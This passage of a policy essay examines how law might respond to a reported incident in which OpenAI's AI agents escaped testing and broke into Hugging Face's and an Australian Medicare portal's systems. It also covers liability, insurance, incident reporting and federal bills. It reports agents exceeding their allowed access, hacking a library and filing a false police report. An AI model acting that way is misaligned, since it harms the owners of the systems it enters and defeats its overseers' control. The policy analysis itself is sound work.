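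The financial penalty may be small. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person deceived, which could make the sum enormous for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices.

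A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the money. Public nuisance law lets a judge address a continuing danger as well as past harm, but the judge would have to decide what safe testing requires. The *LabMD* ruling, which struck down an order requiring a "reasonably designed" security program, does not bind a California court, but the practical difficulty is the same. Someone would have to specify the monitoring and isolation that OpenAI must provide, then check that the specification still made sense for the next model.

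### Private plaintiffs and the federal government

Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups brought a private case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI's models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same state ban on unfair practices. The groups list other incidents involving AI agents, including an attempt to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico and a false report to the Philadelphia police. They also cite Anthropic's statement to investors that the insurance industry as a whole might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, suing for damages after a catastrophe would leave most victims unpaid, which helps explain why the groups want a court to act before one happens.

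Their first obstacle is standing. Since 2004, this law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The California Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an advocacy group can sometimes meet this test by showing that it diverted staff time to deal with the problem, so they may still be able to sue. Hugging Face could show a loss much more easily, but it worked with OpenAI on the investigation, and its chief executive thanked OpenAI for the collaboration. It may therefore have good business reasons not to sue, which illustrates one of the weaknesses Shavell identified in relying on private suits.

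The federal response has been slower and less visible. Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI, "to little avail," according to Mission Local. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* says news outlets reported at the end of September that a Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate. Any resulting case would test the agency's recent position that it addresses problems as they arise.

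#### A break-in that nobody intended

Prosecutors would have an easy case against a person who did what the agents did. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably be a criminal violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that comparison is to a state that acted on purpose. The main offenses under the Act require that someone "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization, and California's computer-crime law requires that they do so knowingly.

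No one at OpenAI appears to have intended to enter Hugging Face's systems. An AI model is not a legal person, so it has no criminal intent of its own, and a company's criminal intent normally comes from the people who work for it. Prosecutors could try to prove that managers knew what the agents were doing and deliberately ignored it. The warnings in May would help them, but knowing that some agents had reached the internet is very different from intending them to break into a particular company. Recklessness is not enough either. One offense covers reckless damage, but only if the access itself was intentional.

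Courts could stretch intent to cover a developer that knowingly runs dangerous agents, but the long dispute over the Act's phrase "exceeds authorized access" is a reason for caution. A negligence claim fits better because the victim only has to show that the developer's carelessness caused a loss the law recognizes. But courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses, so even that claim could fail if the agents had damaged nothing physical.

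### Calls to change SB 53, and Australia's late notice

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but after the break-in it publicly called for a stronger SB 53. Governor Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but changing what companies must report would still take another bill.

The most useful amendment would delete the condition that a loss of control must cause death or bodily injury. The July break-in would then have been reportable without any argument about deception. Legislators could also limit the evaluation exception to behavior that stays inside the test environment. However, the state would receive many trivial reports. If OpenAI alone lost control of agents more than 80 times, the industry might file several hundred reports a year. American nuclear regulators screened 165 event reports in 2024, so an agency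 with engineers to read the reports could manage that number, though California's emergency office would probably have to hire some engineers.

When disclosure is left to the developer, a government can learn of an incident months after it happens. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning stricter controls on AI.

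Hugging Face had caught its intruders and announced the attack itself, so OpenAI had a strong reason to come forward quickly. Australia, which apparently had not noticed the breach, learned of it about three months later. An amended SB 53 would only partly solve this problem, because the report would go to an office in California and the law gives a foreign government no right to see it. Requiring developers to notify whoever their agents have broken into would help victims more directly.

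No authority learned of the Hugging Face break-in through a mandatory report. Each responded to information that one of the two companies had chosen to publish, so the table counts days from OpenAI's disclosure on July 21.

| Route | Trigger | Days to first official step | Information obtained | Sanction so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident, which the state said had not occurred | 20, to the legislative hearing | No mandatory incident report | None |
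| EU AI Act | Voluntary documents that the AI Office found insufficient | 34, if OpenAI was among the first to receive a request | The voluntary documents; any formal answers are not public | None |
| California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws | Public accounts of the break-in | 42 to 71, to the formal investigation; 118 to the lawsuit | OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control, and some redacted messages | None; the state seeks penalties, profits and a court order |
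| Federal Trade Commission | Not public | About 71, to press reports of an investigation | Not public | None |
| Private lawsuit by advocacy groups | Incidents at several developers | 114, to the filing | Mostly public sources | None; the groups seek a court order |

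## Proposals for acting before the first disaster

The break-in at Hugging Face gave officials a serious incident to investigate and did little harm to the public. If the first serious case is a catastrophe, courts and legislators will have had no smaller one to learn from. Some proposals would make developers pay in advance for the risk of a disaster. Others would give officials information or a veto before one happens.

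### What a quiet record shows

Nobody has yet traced a catastrophe of the size described in California's law to an AI model. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a short record without a disaster is compatible with quite a high risk. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe, *p*, is the same every year, and that what happens in one year does not affect the next. The chance of *n* quiet years in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which so long a quiet spell would happen only 5% of the time:

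(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After ten years without a disaster, the upper limit on the yearly chance of one is about 26%, and after a hundred years it is about 3%. To bring the limit below 1 in 1,000, officials would need about 3,000 years without a disaster, just as a drug trial needs about 3,000 patients. The four years since ChatGPT's release only bring it down to about 53%.

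These figures are upper limits, not estimates. Ten years without a disaster are also what anyone would expect if the risk were zero, so the 26% is not evidence that AI is dangerous. Estimating the risk requires a starting assumption. Assuming at the start that every value of *p* is equally likely gives a 1 in 12 chance of a disaster in the eleventh year, while starting with good reasons to think disasters are rare gives a much lower figure.

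The assumption of a constant risk is doubtful for AI, because developers replace their models every few months. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% in the first year and doubles every year after that. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92, or 86%, but the chance of one in the fifth year is 16%. The risks in different years are not independent either, because developers copy each other's methods and may carry the same flaw from one generation of models to the next. A disaster that left no survivors would also never appear in any record.

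### Shavell's four factors and an AI catastrophe

Developers know much more about their own models than officials do, which normally favors liability. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung add in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that a court can judge each case on its facts, while a regulator must keep updating its requirements. But a developer can know its model well and still misjudge the chance of a disaster. Trout expects overconfidence in a young industry with many venture-backed startups, and Shavell found that liability works worse when firms underestimate the danger. A regulator that collected incident reports from every developer would also know things that no single developer does.

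Developers' limited ability to pay damages clearly favors regulation. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million per death, close to the figure US agencies use when they weigh safety rules, the damages would be $10 trillion. The developer would go bankrupt long before paying it, so it would have no financial reason to care whether one million people died or ten million. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges also sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider the full bill unfair.

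It is also uncertain whether a suit would succeed. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. When one company trains a model, another modifies it and a third hosts it, each can blame the others. A court may also excuse a developer that could not have foreseen how a stranger would misuse its model. Developers' warnings about misuse weaken that defense, but some courts have protected gun manufacturers even when the misuse was foreseeable.

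Liability's lower administrative cost matters little when a regulator has only five to ten American companies to supervise. Suppose the regulator employed 500 examiners at $300,000 each, or $150 million a year. They would justify that expense if they reduced the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.015 percentage points. This leaves out the cost to developers, which could be much higher, especially if supervision delayed useful models.

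Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that liability should fill the gap until regulation arrives and support it afterward. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability deals directly with the main problem of developers creating risks for others without bearing the cost. A developer that faced the whole cost would have reason to look for precautions no regulator had thought of. But existing liability law doesn't impose the whole cost of a catastrophe, so Weil's case depends on changing it.

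### Making developers pay earlier

#### Strict liability

The Noema essay argues that frontier developers should be strictly liable, as people who keep wild animals or blast with dynamite already are.

Suppose a developer takes every precaution a court would consider reasonable, and its model still causes an expected $50 million of harm a year. The developer would pay none of this under a negligence rule but all of it under strict liability. Strict liability therefore gives it reason to buy a new safeguard that costs $20 million a year and halves the harm, even if no court would have thought to require it.

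Courts seldom add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, so legislators would probably have to make the change. A Rhode Island bill, described in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), would have let injured non-users sue a developer if its model did something that would be negligent or intentional in a human. It would also have required courts to presume that the model had the mental state the claim needed. This presumption would help in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where no person seems to have intended the intrusion.

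AI Frontiers objects that judges lack technical expertise and would be making important decisions while safety practices are still developing. This is a better argument against negligence than against strict liability, because under strict liability the judge doesn't have to decide what a careful developer would have done. The more serious problem with strict liability is that it doesn't help when the developer can't pay. Victims also still have to prove which model caused the harm.

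#### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when a model causes a smaller harm linked to a risk of catastrophe. This is meant to get around the developer's inability to pay for a catastrophe. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that developers should expect to pay, in total, about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

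For example, suppose a weakness in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $100 million a year. The same weakness also has a 5% chance each year of causing a break-in that does $20 million of damage. If a court would add $2 billion in punitive damages after a break-in, the developer's expected punitive damages are 0.05 × $2 billion, or $100 million a year. This gives the developer reason to fix the weakness, and a large developer could actually pay the award.

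The proposal would need a major change in American law. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of more than nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. The award in this example is 100 times the compensation. The award also depends heavily on the estimated chance of catastrophe, which nobody can check. If that chance were 1 in 100,000, the right award would be $200 million.

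Weil concedes in a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) that liability has trouble with these risks if smaller warning cases are unlikely. If the example's break-in were as rare as the catastrophe, the court would have to award $1 trillion, which the developer could not pay.

Developers might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk, for instance by blocking crude hacking attempts while leaving a model just as able to attack a power grid. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts that this could happen and proposes basing the award on how much preventing the small accidents would also reduce the large risk. The award should be large if halving the small accidents would nearly halve the chance of catastrophe, and small if it would barely change that chance. The rule is sensible, but a court would need good evidence about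 how the risks are connected, which safety researchers have only begun to produce.

The Hugging Face break-in looks like the kind of case Weil has in mind, but Hugging Face has not sued, so no court has been able to award damages.

#### Compulsory insurance

The state could also require developers to insure against catastrophes. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes Weil's version, in which the required coverage grows with a model's dangerous capabilities.

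In the earlier example, a $10 billion firm declined a $20 million safeguard that would have halved its risk of causing $100 billion of harm. If the law made the firm insure against the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be $100 million a year. The safeguard would cut that premium by $50 million, so the firm would buy it.

This works only if the insurer can see whether the safeguard is in place. Otherwise the premium stays at $100 million and the firm saves money by skipping the safeguard. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once somebody else bears the loss. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts, such as inspecting the firm and refusing to cover bad practices, outweigh moral hazard. He recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks and only from a few major developers. Ideally, those developers would form a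 mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers. He would also ban pure captives, insurers owned by the one company they insure, because they move no risk outside that company.

A mutual would give developers a reason to watch each other's safety, much as the Price-Anderson pool does for reactor owners. But five members each paying $100 million a year would need 200 years to collect $100 billion, so the mutual would need outside investors or a government guarantee from the start.

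Insurers also lack data. If an insurer had only a record of ten years without a disaster to go on, the fair premium for $100 billion of coverage could be anywhere from almost nothing to $26 billion a year. The insurer would have to rely on test results and expert judgment, as nuclear insurers did in 1957. A premium based on a poor estimate could still encourage safety if it fell whenever a developer improved its safety. But if the premium were far too low, the state would be requiring developers to buy insurance that gave false assurance.

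### Better-designed statutes

#### Regulating companies instead of models

California and the EU both decide which models their rules cover based on the computing power used in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that this is a poor measure and getting worse. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047. Models of this type improve when given more computing power to work through a question, which a training threshold doesn't count.

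Computing power is also hard to count. If one model generates the training data for another, a regulator has to decide whether to count the computing power used to generate that data toward the second model's total. The same problem arises when a training run fails halfway and engineers restart it. Developers would have reason to choose whichever counting method kept a model below the threshold, and different states could choose different methods.

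Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing. A company that spent $2 billion a year would have to manage the risks of its small models as well as its largest one, protect its research secrets, and guard against sabotage by its staff. Such a law could also cover a dangerous internal test, even if the company never sold the model. That would avoid disputes like the one over whether the EU's AI Act applied to OpenAI's test in July.

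Spending is also a proxy, and a spending threshold would miss a company that built a dangerous model cheaply. That could happen if a small team learned to match the leading developers or retrained an open model for harmful uses. For now, a spending threshold probably works better than a computing threshold, since frontier development costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A legislature could use both tests, as SB 53 partly does with its revenue threshold, but it would cover more companies if meeting either one were enough.

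#### Licensed private overseers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) doubts that a single government regulator could keep up with AI. He proposes that the government license several private bodies to set standards and check developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that met the standards would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

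A developer that expected to pay $30 million a year in misuse claims would join if certification cost $10 million. Protection against claims from a catastrophe would be worth much less. If misuse of a model had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, a developer with $50 billion in assets would expect to lose only $5 million a year, because it could never pay more than it had. The expected harm to society would be $100 million a year. So developers would join mostly to avoid ordinary lawsuits, though the overseers' most important job would be preventing disasters.

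Developers would also choose their overseer, and might choose the most lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against overseers competing to be lenient, and the government would oversee the private bodies. But if an overseer were careless, victims of misuse would have lost their right to sue in exchange for very little. Van der Merwe and colleagues advise legislators to be cautious about giving companies immunity for following the rules.

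#### Reporting near misses

Near-miss reports partly make up for the lack of disasters to count. Suppose developers report 200 losses of control a year, and engineers judge that 1 in 10,000 such events would become a catastrophe. The yearly risk is then about 2%, but if the right fraction is 1 in a million, it is 0.02%. Nuclear regulators use equipment-failure records to estimate this fraction, and nobody has such records for AI. Even without an estimate, the reports would show which failures happen repeatedly and whether losses of control become rarer for the same amount of testing.

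Incident reporting conflicts with the punitive damages Weil proposes. If a report of a near miss could help a victim win $2 billion, a developer's lawyers would want as few written reports as possible. American aviation regulators deal with a milder version of this problem by generally not penalizing pilots who promptly report unintentional violations. Legislators could similarly keep AI incident reports out of court while letting victims use other evidence, but victims would then lose some of the best proof of what went wrong.

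#### Testing and waiting before the next model

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five principles for federal law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping AI development but argues that developers need to slow down enough to manage it safely. Stanton (2026) describes the proposal in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Developers would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models, and the government could block a release, an internal use or a training run. Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as its employees.

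The government would also limit how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry, and developers would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself. Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January.

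A waiting period is meant to give people time to examine a model before its flaws affect its successor. Suppose each model takes 120 days to help produce the next. A 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 180 days and cut the number of generations in three years from nine to six. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model while they waited. The wait makes AI safer only if testers can find the flaws. Officials would also have to decide how capable a model must be before the wait applies.

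David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). Writing about an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf had already pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. The charge of regulatory capture fits compulsory audits better than the waiting period. Large companies can afford audits more easily than new ones, but a waiting period hurts the leading developer most because rivals can catch up during it.

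Chinese rivals could catch up too. Amodei would combine the rules with strict limits on China's access to advanced chips, so his safety plan depends on export controls working. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. But *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also asked for strict limits within days of the essay.

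### The bills in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Auditors licensed by the center would check them.

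*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that the two introduced the draft's main oversight provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. King, a supporter, explains that the licensed auditors would judge whether a developer's framework, if followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. That would stop companies from writing themselves undemanding frameworks, which SB 53 allows. The bill resembles Ball's proposal for private overseers, except that very large developers could not opt out.

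Senators discussed a stronger bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would impose a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Courts normally judge whether someone took reasonable care only after somebody is hurt, but the bill would let officials apply that standard beforehand. They would have to decide what is reasonable without any decided cases to guide them.

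Other senators took different positions that fall:

- Brian Schatz, who was behind a September bill with Mark Warner, argued that Congress should act before something "horrifying" happens, as Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, reports.
- Another September measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules for AI companies, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*.
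- Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, as described by Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.
- Maria Cantwell called for mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing, according to Stiffler (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*.

State law is one of the main points of dispute. In a September letter to Senate leaders, a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked that the federal government set binding standards itself and leave states free to go further. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum. Liccardo, a member of the House, would instead have the Commerce Department's center define best practices, and would protect companies that met them from state-law liability for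 the type of risk those practices address. This would reward companies for matching their best competitors, but if the whole industry's practices were poor, matching the best of them would not make a model safe.

Many of these plans also depend on expertise that hardly exists yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal was much more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure danger, where to set thresholds, or who would do the assessments. Congress could license auditors quickly, but it would take longer to train people who could tell a safe model from one that only behaves well during tests.

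Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader has called AI a top priority. Steven Cohen, a public-affairs professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the administration to veto whatever they passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so a new law would probably need either the president's agreement or many Republican votes.

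### How much evidence is enough

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding strong proof of harm before regulating favors delay. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used such demands to postpone rules for years. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document and report risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan, from a more skeptical side of the debate, also think reducing uncertainty may be the main purpose of frontier regulation for now.

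In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt calls on governments to prepare for rare, extreme events from AI, as they try to do for pandemics and financial crises. He argues that the market gives developers little reason to prevent harms spread across a whole society, because they don't pay for them, and that early regulatory proposals concentrated on more immediate problems.

Opponents reply that lawmakers who act without evidence will probably regulate the wrong thing. The Cicero Institute's *Rejecting AI Planning* argues that AI changes too fast for neat definitions and fixed rules. Examples include the computing threshold that missed o1-mini and the EU's first draft, which had no rules for general-purpose models. Amodei (2026) concedes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the right policies were hard to design while nobody knew what form AI's effects would take. That is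 partly why Anthropic and other safety advocates first focused on modest measures such as transparency laws.

How much this objection matters depends on what the law costs. Suppose a strict licensing law costs $2 billion a year. If it targets the right danger, it lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth $10 billion a year. If it targets the wrong danger, it does nothing. The law is worth passing if the chance that lawmakers have chosen correctly is above 20%. A reporting law that cost $50 million a year and had a tenth of the effect would need only a chance above 5%. People who agree about the danger can still disagree about a licensing law, but even someone quite skeptical that lawmakers have chosen correctly has reason to accept a reporting law.

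A mistaken law could do lasting harm, but the calculation includes only the money it would waste. A licensing system could keep out a new company with a safer design, and established companies would then lobby to preserve the system. Rules aimed at one danger could also draw safety researchers away from a worse one. If Congress overrode state laws with a weak standard, states could not correct the mistake. Legislators are also slow to fix old statutes, as Dickinson's example of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act shows.

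Congress could limit the damage by making a statute expire after a few years unless renewed. But a good law would then lapse whenever Congress could not agree to renew it, and a developer that disliked the rules would have reason to lobby for a deadlock.
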